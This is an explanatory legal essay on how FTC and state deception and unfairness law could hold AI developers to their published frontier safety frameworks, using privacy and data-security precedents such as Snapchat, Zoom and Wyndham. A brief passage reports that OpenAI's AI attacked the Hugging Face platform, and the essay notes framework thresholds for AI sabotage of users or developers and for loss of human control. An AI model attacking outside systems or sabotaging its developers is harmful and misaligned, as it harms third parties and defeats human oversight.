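# How deception and unfair-practices law enforces the safety commitments companies write for themselves

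## Who enforces a company's published promises, and what AI developers have promised

In the United States, the government can sue a company for breaking a public promise that no law required it to make. These promises concern how the company handles personal data, protects its systems or, more recently, tests its artificial intelligence (AI) for dangerous abilities. The main public enforcers are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, and the state attorneys general. The largest AI developers began publishing safety promises in 2023, and the same officials can now compare those promises with what the developers do, much as they have long done with privacy policies.

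Deception law forbids misleading people in the course of business, so a company can be liable for a false statement it made voluntarily. Suppose two online shops both store card numbers without encryption. The first has never mentioned encryption, but the second states on its website that it encrypts all payment data. Only the second has told its customers something false, and it can be liable for that even if no statute required either shop to encrypt anything. A company that publishes a description of its own conduct gives enforcers a standard to compare that conduct with.

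### Deception, unfairness and the two routes to an order

The federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or chooses. This definition comes from a Commission policy statement and requires neither intent nor actual harm. The second shop can therefore violate the rule as soon as its sentence about encryption is false, even if no thief ever reads the card numbers. Broken promises fit most naturally under deception, because the promise is itself the representation made to consumers.

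A company can act unfairly under the Act without having promised anything. Congress defined conduct as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. The first shop, which said nothing, could therefore be liable if its unprotected files exposed customers to fraud they could not prevent. The FTC has to prove more about consequences in such a case than in a deception case.

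The FTC investigates, usually in private, before it accuses anyone. In consumer protection matters, its staff use the civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, testimony or written answers. A company can petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it. The power to compel this information matters for promises about internal practice because outsiders cannot tell from reading a privacy policy or safety document whether the company's staff follow it.

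If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they can issue an administrative complaint, which starts a case inside the agency. A company that settles signs a consent agreement without admitting liability. The FTC normally takes public comment on the proposed order for thirty days before deciding whether to make it final. A company that contests the charges goes before an administrative law judge in a proceeding much like a trial. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission, and a company that loses there can appeal to a federal court of appeals. A company that later breaks a final order risks civil penalties.

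Under Section 13(b) of the Act, the FTC can also go directly to a federal district court to seek an injunction against a company that is violating the law or is about to. A preliminary injunction stops the conduct while the administrative case runs. In what the statute calls "proper cases", the court can make the injunction permanent, even if the FTC has not already ruled the conduct unlawful.

Customers can also sue. A business-law textbook from Lumen Learning gives the example of a manufacturer who advertises retreaded tyres as new. A buyer could cancel the purchase or claim damages, but suits are expensive, awards are usually small, and a few suits will not stop a determined fraudster. The FTC can act against the whole practice without proving each customer's loss, and state agencies have similar powers.

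State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, most of whom are elected, do most of this work at the state level. Each enforces a state consumer protection statute that forbids deceptive and often unfair business practices in language similar to Section 5's. The statutes differ in wording and penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), for example, covers unlawful as well as unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of another law can itself support a claim. An attorney general can act without the FTC's permission, including when the FTC chooses not to act. A developer with customers across the country may therefore have to defend the same promise against the FTC and several states at once.

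### What a frontier AI framework contains

AI developers have put most of their safety promises into frontier AI frameworks. In these documents, developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires the largest developers to publish one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute lists topics that a framework must cover, but the company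 still writes the content.

Most frameworks are chains of if-then rules. The developer first names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without new protections. It then runs capability evaluations, tests of what the model can do. To test for hacking ability, evaluators might give the model a practice network and see whether it can break in. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone inside the company then decides whether to release the model.

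One OpenAI model, Astra, went through this chain in the summer of 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was pausing internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, because the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concludes that Astra had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, it can discover previously unknown security flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing every stage. That finding meant Astra needed stronger safeguards for release.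 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was also revising the framework, a few weeks after OpenAI's AI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

OpenAI has a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts to specific regulatory duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers of risk for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of human control. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Before deployment,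 OpenAI runs a set of evaluations and compares the results with performance levels set in advance. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds what OpenAI considers acceptable, it undertakes not to deploy the model without further measures.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate ones in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage their users or developers, and one for the automation of research. But Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It declines to commit to following those recommendations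 unilaterally, arguing that a lone pause could leave the field to less careful rivals. It still promises to delay in a narrower case, where it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one.

Anthropic now uses Risk Reports to make deployment decisions, and has promised to publish them every three to six months. Each report describes test results and safeguards and explains whether the models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help govern the company, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how much risk other developers' models already pose.

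Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the if-then pattern more closely. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, tests its models for signs that they are approaching one, and plans safeguards for when they do. METR's survey, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, lists version 3.0 of the framework.

Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and deals with SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. Its best-known policy and the text it wrote for California are therefore different documents, as they are at OpenAI. An enforcer alleging under SB 53 that a company failed to follow its framework would naturally start from the California text, but one bringing a deception claim could start from any public statement that was likely to mislead consumers on a point that mattered to them.

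### Why a testing method is harder to enforce than encryption

Every capability evaluation depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They can write better prompts, give the model tools, let it try repeatedly or train it further on the task. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into a practice computer on any single attempt, testers who let it try once will most likely record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with thirty it is about 96%. A report that a model "could not" break in therefore means little unless the reader also knows how hard the testers tried. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

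In the same document, OpenAI makes a promise that is easier to check. It says it protects unreleased model weights by encrypting them in storage and in transit. An investigator could use a civil investigative demand to request the system settings, access logs and an engineer's testimony, and could probably determine from them whether OpenAI kept the promise. The parties might still argue about weak keys or a forgotten backup, but engineers broadly agree on what it means to encrypt a file.

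A few pages earlier, OpenAI says that its risk assessment includes "state-of-the-art evaluations". If outside researchers later got a far higher score from the same model, OpenAI's testers may have made too little effort, or the researchers may have used methods that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. To show that the statement was misleading, an enforcer would have to establish what counted as the state of the art at the time and persuade a judge that OpenAI fell short of it. Even a clearly bad test result would not settle whether the model had crossed a threshold, because OpenAI reserves that determination for a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic is more open about this gap. It says that it cannot currently give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, which leaves an enforcer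 little to measure the company against.

Some claims about AI are easier to check. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that whether a product works is often easier to measure than other questions in AI policy. If a vendor advertises software that detects 98% of forged documents, an investigator can test it on forged documents. By contrast, outsiders can judge a developer's statement about its testing methods only from internal records and expert opinion, because the statement concerns the quality of the developer's own work.

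The wording of the frameworks adds to the difficulty. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the criteria were demanding for such a young field, the scoring involved judgement, and the study predates both OpenAI's legal framework and Anthropic's current policy. The findings about language are more useful here. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and many set thresholds using words like "severe" that have no measurable meaning. Stelling and colleagues concluded that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether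 a company has kept its commitments, and said it was legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

Still, some promises about testing are nearly as checkable as encryption. OpenAI states that covered models undergo evaluations before deployment, and if it released one without running any, its own records would show it. Checking whether Anthropic published a Risk Report within six months of the last one only requires comparing dates. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 falls somewhere in between. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company designed it to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, which gives an investigator a number to check, but that number is only a design goal. The hardest cases will be those in which a company ran its tests on time and in good faith, and the dispute is over whether they were thorough enough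 to match what it had published.

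## When a published statement becomes a deceptive act

The FTC set out its test for deception in an October 1983 letter answering a House committee's questions about its enforcement policy (FTC, 1983). It drew the principles in the letter, known as the Policy Statement on Deception, from its own decisions and those of the courts. Two commissioners dissented. The letter has shaped deception cases ever since, though it is neither a statute nor a regulation. A federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), according to a legal outline by ANA (2025), an advertisers' association.

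### What the FTC has to show

A deception case starts with a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC determines what an express claim means from its words. For an implied claim, it looks at the whole document, including which phrases appear next to each other, and sometimes uses surveys or expert testimony to show how readers understood it. For example, "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" appeared on a Listerine label directly before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that buyers would read the two together as a claim that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds.

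A statement can be deceptive because of what it omits. A company does not have to publish everything a consumer might like to know, but it must disclose whatever is needed to keep its other statements from misleading. A developer could face a deception claim if it reported that its model had failed a test of hacking ability without mentioning that the testers had given the model only one attempt.

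The FTC then asks how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the statement. A company is not liable for every odd reading, such as the belief that "Danish pastry" must be made in Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company addresses a particular group, such as doctors in a drug advertisement, the FTC judges the statement by what a reasonable member of that group would know. A corporate security team might therefore read "state-of-the-art evaluations" more narrowly than a member of the public would.

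The statement must also be material. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, for implied claims that the seller intended to make, and for claims that significantly involve health or safety. For express claims, it adopted the Supreme Court's reasoning that a business that pays to promote something presumably believes customers care about it. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence. Where no presumption applies, the FTC may need a reliable survey, credible testimony or proof that people pay more for products with the advertised feature. It does not have to prove injury separately, because it treats injury and materiality as the same concept. Materiality can be hard for a company to contest. In *Kraft*, the company argued that its calcium claims for cheese slices had not mattered to buyers, but the court upheld the Commission's finding that they had.

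Intent is not one of these elements because the law protects the consumer's choice, which an honest mistake can distort as much as a lie. Evidence of what a company knew can still help the FTC, which presumes that a claim is material if the seller knew or should have known it was false.

### The evidence behind an objective claim

When a company makes an objective claim about its product, the FTC assumes consumers will believe the company has grounds for it. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) said that a company must have a reasonable basis for such a claim before publishing it. A company that guesses correctly has still violated Section 5, though the FTC often sees no point in suing once it has evidence that the claim is true.

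The amount of evidence a company needs depends first on its own words. If it writes "tests prove", it must have at least the tests it describes. If it doesn't specify a level of support, the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. The FTC has defined a reasonable basis for health and safety claims as "competent and reliable scientific evidence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) explains.

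Disputes over this standard can be long. In *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C.*, which concerned efficacy claims for a pain-relief cream, the administrative law judge compiled a record of more than 6,500 pages and wrote a 127-page opinion against the company. The Commission agreed that the company had lacked a reasonable basis for its claims, and the appeals court affirmed.

Suppose a developer writes that its evaluations show a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer must have had those evaluations when it published the claim. Whether they were good enough would depend partly on what experts considered reasonable, including how hard testers should try to elicit the model's abilities. If experts agreed that a single attempt per task reveals little, a developer that allowed the model only one would have a weak basis for saying "cannot".

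The FTC could charge that a developer's claim about its model was false, or that the developer lacked a reasonable basis for the claim when publishing it. If outside researchers later get the model to do what the developer said it could not, their result can support the first charge whenever it was produced, but it does not by itself prove the second. A flat statement about what a model can do is therefore riskier than a statement about which tests the developer ran.

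### Promises of a specific fact

The FTC has had its clearest successes with promises that it could compare directly with a company's systems. Its first internet privacy case was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages for over 2 million members. According to the FTC, GeoCities told applicants that it would use their personal details only to send them the offers they asked for, and that it would not release "optional" details, such as income and marital status, without permission. The FTC alleged that GeoCities disclosed both kinds of information to outside companies, which used it to target members with other marketing.

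Another count of the complaint concerned children. The FTC alleged that GeoCities claimed to collect and keep the information children gave when they joined a club or entered contests, when outside volunteers did so (*Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, 1998). GeoCities settled in 1998 without admitting a violation, and the Commission made the order final in February 1999. The order barred further misrepresentations about personal information and required a clear privacy notice.

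Snapchat told users that photo and video messages would "disappear forever" after a time the sender chose. The FTC alleged in 2014 that recipients could keep the messages by opening Snapchat through other companies' apps, which people had downloaded millions of times. Snapchat allegedly kept making the claim after a security researcher warned it about this. The FTC also alleged that Snapchat collected location data after saying in its privacy policy that it did not, and that poor security let attackers compile 4.6 million usernames and phone numbers. Snapchat settled, accepting a ban on further misrepresentations and 20 years of independent monitoring of its privacy programme.

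The FTC's case over Snapchat's disappearing messages is a useful precedent for claims about AI capabilities. Snapchat's deletion feature worked inside the official app, but the FTC judged the claim by what recipients could do with easily available tools. A developer who says that a model "cannot" do something could be judged the same way.

Zoom, the video-meeting company, advertised "end-to-end" encryption. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a standard under which only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message, not even the company carrying it. The paper calls the underlying guarantee a term of art with a precise meaning. In November 2020, the FTC alleged that Zoom kept encryption keys that could have let it see the content of customers' meetings, and that it encrypted some meetings less strongly than it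 advertised. Zoom settled, under an order that became final in early 2021 and required a security programme with regular outside assessments. Because engineers already agreed on what "end-to-end" meant, the FTC did not have to argue that Zoom should have offered it.

### "Reasonable" security and other qualified standards

Many companies promise only a level of care. The drug maker Eli Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take Prozac, an antidepressant. On 27 June 2001, an employee sent the subscribers a message that showed all 669 of their email addresses (FTC, 2002).

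Lilly's privacy policy used soft language, saying that the company "respects the privacy of visitors" and feels it is important to maintain it, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The FTC read Lilly's policies and sign-up pages as claiming that the company took appropriate steps to protect personal information. In *Eli Lilly and Co.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2002), it alleged that Lilly had missed basic steps: the employee had no experience with the program and little supervision, and nobody tested the program internally before the email went out. According to the FTC, these failures also broke some of Lilly's own written policies.

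The FTC accepted that Eli Lilly's disclosure of personal information was unintentional but brought the case anyway. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, described it as the first time the agency had prosecuted an unintentional violation of a website's privacy policy. Lilly agreed to a 20-year order and a security programme. It also paid $160,000 to a group of states, as E-TIPS (2002) reported in *Eli Lilly Fined for Accidental Disclosure of Personal Information*.

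Later that year, the FTC brought a case that did not involve a leak. Microsoft had said that Passport, its service for signing in to many websites with one password, achieved "a high level of Web Security". In its complaint, *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), the FTC read this and similar phrases as a claim that Microsoft took reasonable and appropriate measures. It alleged that the company lacked reasonable procedures to prevent and detect intrusions, watch for weaknesses and keep the records needed for a security audit. The complaint did not allege that anyone had broken in, and the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, said, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act."

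Microsoft settled and agreed to have an independent professional certify its security programme every two years. Microsoft (2002) said it had spent a year giving the FTC information about its policies and security measures. An enforcer could similarly ask for the procedures and records behind a promise about AI testing before any model has caused harm.

A security flaw does not automatically show that a company's measures were unreasonable. In 2003, a publicised weakness in Microsoft's Passport service allowed any user to change another user's password. FTC staff then investigated whether Microsoft had failed to take the appropriate measures required by an FTC order. Similarly, if a model did something its developer's evaluations had missed, that would be a reason to examine the evaluations, but it would not prove that they were inadequate.

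The FTC faced more resistance from D-Link, which makes routers and internet cameras. In a 2017 lawsuit, it alleged that D-Link advertised its products with phrases such as "easy to secure" and "advanced network security" while leaving well-known flaws in them, including unchangeable passwords built into the camera software. That September, a federal judge in California held that the FTC had to plead its deception claims with the detail required in fraud cases, and he dismissed two of the five deception counts. He also dismissed the single unfairness count, because the FTC had alleged only a risk of injury and had not identified anyone who was harmed. He suggested that this count might have been stronger if the FTC had tied it to D-Link's statements. The parties settled in 2019, before trial, and D-Link agreed to a security programme without admitting liability.

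D-Link's partial win shows that an enforcer needs to identify the exact statement and the facts that make it false. It also shows why a published promise helps the FTC when nobody has yet been harmed. The phrase "industry standard" adds a difficulty because its meaning depends on what other companies do. The hotel group Wyndham used it in its privacy policy, and payment security at least had established practices for comparison. AI evaluation has fewer. In Lilly and Microsoft, the FTC pointed to missing basics such as staff training and security records, so the most likely target would be a developer that skipped steps nearly every specialist expects. A deception case would be much harder to win if specialists disagreed about whether 10 or 100 attempts were enough.

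### Future intentions, opinions and puffery

Breaking a promise can also be deceptive. The FTC's 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice and cites companies that did not honour guarantees of prompt delivery or refunds. In a privacy case described by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the FTC alleged, among other things, that Liberty Financial falsely told website visitors they would receive newsletters if they supplied personal information. In each example, customers gave the company money or information and did not get what it had promised in return.

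A developer's statement that it will pause if a model becomes too dangerous is harder to challenge as deceptive than a promise to deliver something to a customer, because the condition for pausing may never arise. An enforcer would have a stronger case if it could show that the company did not really have the policy it described, or never intended to carry it out. Even that is difficult to show if the statement uses phrases such as "may consider", since a company that considered a pause only briefly has arguably done what it said. If the company sincerely held the policy and later changed it, the case would depend partly on how it handled the change.

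Calling a statement an opinion gives a company only limited protection. The FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone if consumers understand their source and limits. But it can act if the speaker does not hold the opinion or misstates its basis, and it generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact. Consumers would probably take the published result of OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about a threshold as an expert finding. OpenAI could be wrong in good faith, but it would risk a deception claim if it said its judgment rested on evidence it had never gathered.

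Puffery is the vaguest kind of claim and carries the least legal risk for companies. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, defines puffery to include claims so exaggerated that no one is likely to believe them. A developer that calls itself "deeply committed to safety" is probably puffing. But context can defeat a puffery defence. When the seller of a television antenna called it an "electronic miracle", the Commission rejected the defence because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other exaggerated claims. Readers might similarly take "the world's safest model", printed above a chart of test results, as a claim that the tests had established it.

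### Saying that you follow a voluntary code

The FTC has also brought many cases against companies that claimed to follow voluntary codes. Under the Safe Harbor programme, which began in 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union if they certified to the US Department of Commerce that they followed a set of privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015. Privacy Shield replaced it in 2016 and worked in much the same way until the court struck it down too in 2020. Companies did not have to join either programme, but if they publicly claimed to take part, the FTC could hold them to that claim.

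In most of these cases, the company's website claimed a current certification, but the Commerce Department's records showed that the company had let it lapse or had never completed it. The FTC brought its first such Safe Harbor cases in 2009 and its first Privacy Shield cases in 2017, and it generally settled them without a fine. A smaller group concerned compliance with the programs' principles. In 2011, the FTC alleged that Google had broken Safe Harbor's rules on notice and choice when it used Gmail users' information to launch Buzz, a social network. Google settled. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, did not answer the complaint against it, and in 2019 the Commission went beyond allegations and found that the firm had falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield after its certification lapsed.

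The FTC's 2014 case against TRUSTe was similar to one about a false testing claim. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they met its privacy standards, and it said that it rechecked each site every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Because the FTC alleged that these checks never happened, it did not need to decide how thorough a good privacy review is.

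### Are the White House pledges promises to consumers?

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One was to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find dangers, including biological and cyber risks. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

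A voluntary text can still lead to a deception case, as Privacy Shield did. It is harder to say whether a company that signs a document with the president is speaking to consumers. The FTC can police only commercial speech this way, and the FTC (2016) says it traditionally identifies such speech using the factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. They include whether the speech is paid advertising, whether it refers to a specific product and its qualities, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A signature at a government ceremony fits the first two poorly. The companies also made their pledges to the government, whereas Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield members published theirs in privacy policies addressed to the people whose data they held.

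The case is stronger when a company repeats the pledge itself. OpenAI posted the 2023 commitments on its website, and a company that told customers "we test every new model as we promised the White House" would be making a claim about its products. Even then, the company could base a defence on the wording of the commitments. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so a developer could argue that SB 53 had already replaced some of them.

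The FTC said in 1984 that approval from a self-regulatory group does not automatically protect a company from prosecution, and it would probably treat approval from the 2026 accord's external auditor the same way. A company that falsely told customers an outside auditor had checked its controls would be making a claim similar to TRUSTe's.

### If users never read the safety documents

Most chatbot users have probably never opened the developer's safety framework, so the developer could argue that a sentence deep inside it misled nobody and affected nobody's choice.

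The FTC asks whether a statement is likely to mislead, so it does not need to find a customer who read and believed it. It has also built cases on documents that few people read closely, such as the privacy policy that contained Snapchat's statement about location data. But Snapchat, GeoCities, Lilly, Microsoft and Zoom all settled, so no court decided whether their statements were material.

The second part of the objection is stronger. The presumption that express claims are material rests on the idea that a company promotes what it thinks customers care about. That idea fits an advertisement better than a compliance document that the company publishes because California requires it. The FTC also often refuses to let a company correct a misleading headline in small type, because consumers may not read that far. A developer could use the same reasoning to argue that consumers are unlikely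 to choose a chatbot because of something on page 30 of its framework.

The presumption that safety claims are material may help an enforcer less than it first appears to. When the FTC considered safety claims for Firestone tyres, the danger was to the people driving on them. A frontier AI framework mostly addresses catastrophes that would harm people who may never have used the model. Consumers may still care about that, and the FTC accepts their preferences without judging them. Its 1983 statement cites a legal authority that recognises "more-or-less sentimental considerations" as material. Some people may avoid a developer they consider reckless, just as some avoid eggs from caged hens, but survey evidence would strengthen an enforcer's case.

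Business customers may provide better evidence. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier can ask how the company tests its models and make the answer a condition of buying. If the supplier's sales team answers with a paragraph copied from the framework, the FTC has evidence that a customer read the statement and why it mattered to the purchase.

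## FTC v. Wyndham and the unfairness route

The FTC can bring an unfairness claim even if no customer read the company's promises, because the claim depends on how the company's conduct affected consumers. In its lawsuit against the hotel group Wyndham, the FTC alleged both deception and unfairness over the same security failures, and the courts considered Wyndham's privacy policy when analysing both claims.

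According to the law professors Hartzog and Solove, the FTC's first data-security complaints, in the late 1990s, accused companies of breaking promises they had made, usually in a privacy policy. By 2005 the agency was also charging companies with unfair security practices. Nearly all of them settled, but Wyndham fought the charge, so federal judges had to decide whether Section 5 covered poor computer security.

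### The break-ins and the privacy policy

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. It required each hotel to buy a computer system and configure it to Wyndham's specifications. These systems stored guests' names, addresses and card details and connected to Wyndham's network in Phoenix, Arizona, so a weakness at one hotel could expose guests at the others.

The appeals court opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (Ambro, 2015) summarizes the FTC's account of three intrusions. In April 2008, hackers entered the network of a Phoenix hotel and guessed usernames and passwords until they got into an administrator account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted information on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to a domain in Russia. In March 2009, hackers again used an administrator account and took the card details of about 50,000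 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed two months later, after customers complained of fraudulent charges, and found malicious software from the first attack on more than 30 hotels' systems. A third intrusion in late 2009 exposed data on about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels, and Wyndham learned of it only when a card company passed on complaints in January 2010. The FTC put the total at more than 619,000 consumers and at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

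The agency blamed the breaches on basic security failures. Wyndham allegedly let hotels store card details in readable text. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. Wyndham did not use firewalls, which restrict traffic between networks, at critical points between the hotels, the corporate network and the internet. One hotel connected with an operating system that had not had a security update in more than three years. Wyndham also lacked an adequate list of the computers on its network, so it could not trace the source of at least one attack.

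Wyndham told customers in a policy on its website that it protected their information with "industry standard practices". It mentioned 128-bit encryption and promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to maintain firewalls, though it also warned that "guaranteed security" does not exist. The FTC alleged that Wyndham did not use the encryption, firewalls and other commercially reasonable methods that the policy described.

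The FTC sued Wyndham in June 2012, with one count of deception and one of unfairness. Wyndham moved to dismiss both. On such a motion, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

### The deception count goes forward

In April 2014, District Judge Salas refused to dismiss either count in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (Salas, 2014). On the deception count, Wyndham argued that its policy described only its own network, because the policy's definition of "we" excluded the branded hotels. Salas pointed out that the same policy stated that it applied to "hotels of our Brands located in the United States", so a reasonable customer could read it as covering hotel data that Wyndham controlled. She could not decide on a motion to dismiss how customers would actually have understood the policy, because that was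 a question of fact.

Wyndham also complained that the FTC had not said which security practices were standard in the hotel industry. Salas thought it would be incongruous to let a company tell the public that it followed industry standards but bar the FTC from filing a complaint about that claim until the agency had issued regulations. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that advertises "state-of-the-art evaluations" could not get a deception case dismissed merely because no regulation defines the phrase.

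Unlike the judge in the later D-Link case, Salas doubted that the FTC must plead deception with the detail required for fraud. She found the complaint against Wyndham detailed enough either way.

Salas certified only her unfairness ruling for immediate appeal, so the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, never reviewed the deception count. It considered whether the FTC could use its unfairness power against poor computer security and, if so, whether Wyndham had fair notice that its practices could break the law.

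### Weighing the harm against the cost of preventing it

Congress wrote the modern unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), following the FTC's 1980 policy statement. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC may use established public policy as evidence, but not as its main basis for finding a practice unfair.

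Wyndham said nobody had suffered a substantial injury. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50, and the company said the major card brands waive even that. Salas replied that the FTC had alleged unreimbursed charges and lost access to funds, and that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The alleged loss of $10.6 million averages about $17 for each of the 619,000 consumers. Businesses may have borne some of that loss, since the FTC alleged financial injury to both consumers and businesses without dividing the total between them.

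Wyndham also argued that customers could have avoided any loss by asking their card issuers to cancel the charges. Judge Salas would not accept this as a rule for every case, because whether customers could reasonably have protected themselves depended on the facts.

Ambro described the last part of the test as weighing the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers. Neither court put numbers on this, but suppose a hotel group without firewalls has a 60% chance of a breach that would cost its guests $10 million, and firewalls would reduce that chance to 10%. The firewalls would save guests $5 million on average. Leaving them out could be unfair if they added only $1 million to guests' total bills, because guests would be worse off without them, but if they added $8 million, the comparison would favour the hotel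 group.

On the FTC's allegations, the expected harm from a breach clearly outweighed the cost of better security. Wyndham had left some factory-set passwords in place on a network holding hundreds of thousands of card numbers, and replacing them would have cost almost nothing. Its position weakened after each attack because the hackers kept using similar methods, which made another breach easier to predict.

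Wyndham objected that it was itself a victim of crime, and told the district court that the lawsuit was like punishing a furniture store for being robbed. Ambro answered on appeal that a company can be liable for a foreseeable harm even if someone else's crime is the more immediate cause, and Wyndham had not claimed that the attacks were unforeseeable. In the district court, Salas had cited a 2010 appeals court ruling against a website that created and delivered unverified cheques for its users, a service that fraudsters abused extensively. On that reasoning, an AI developer could not escape an unfairness claim simply because a criminal used its model to cause the harm.

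Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next regulate the locks on hotel doors and sue supermarkets that were careless about banana peels. Ambro called this argument "alarmist" and said that a supermarket whose peels had tripped 619,000 customers would hardly deserve immunity.

Congress had passed later statutes giving the FTC specific powers over credit-report data, financial institutions and children's websites. Wyndham argued that these would have been pointless if the agency already had general authority over data security. Both courts disagreed, because the later statutes added duties and powers that Section 5 did not contain, and so did not remove the FTC's authority over the rest of the subject.

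This test would be harder to apply to the catastrophic risks in frontier AI frameworks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion loss has an expected cost of $10 million, about the same as the fraud in Wyndham's case. But the statute covers only injury that has happened or is "likely", and a judge might find that a one-in-a-thousand risk is not likely, however large the loss. The Wyndham courts did not have to consider this, because the FTC alleged that customers had already lost money.

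### How the privacy policy helped prove unfairness

Although the deception count was not before him, Ambro used the privacy policy in his unfairness analysis. Wyndham had cited a dictionary to argue that a practice is unfair only if it is "not equitable". Ambro did not decide whether the law required this, because Wyndham's alleged conduct would meet the requirement anyway. In his view, a company does not treat people equitably if it attracts privacy-conscious customers with a promise, spends too little to keep it, exposes them to financial losses and keeps the profits.

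The policy also bore on whether customers could have avoided the harm. The FTC argued that they had no reason to book with another hotel chain, because Wyndham had falsely told them that its security met industry standards. Wyndham did not dispute this. Ambro found the inference plausible at that stage, so the policy was "directly relevant to whether Wyndham's conduct was unfair".

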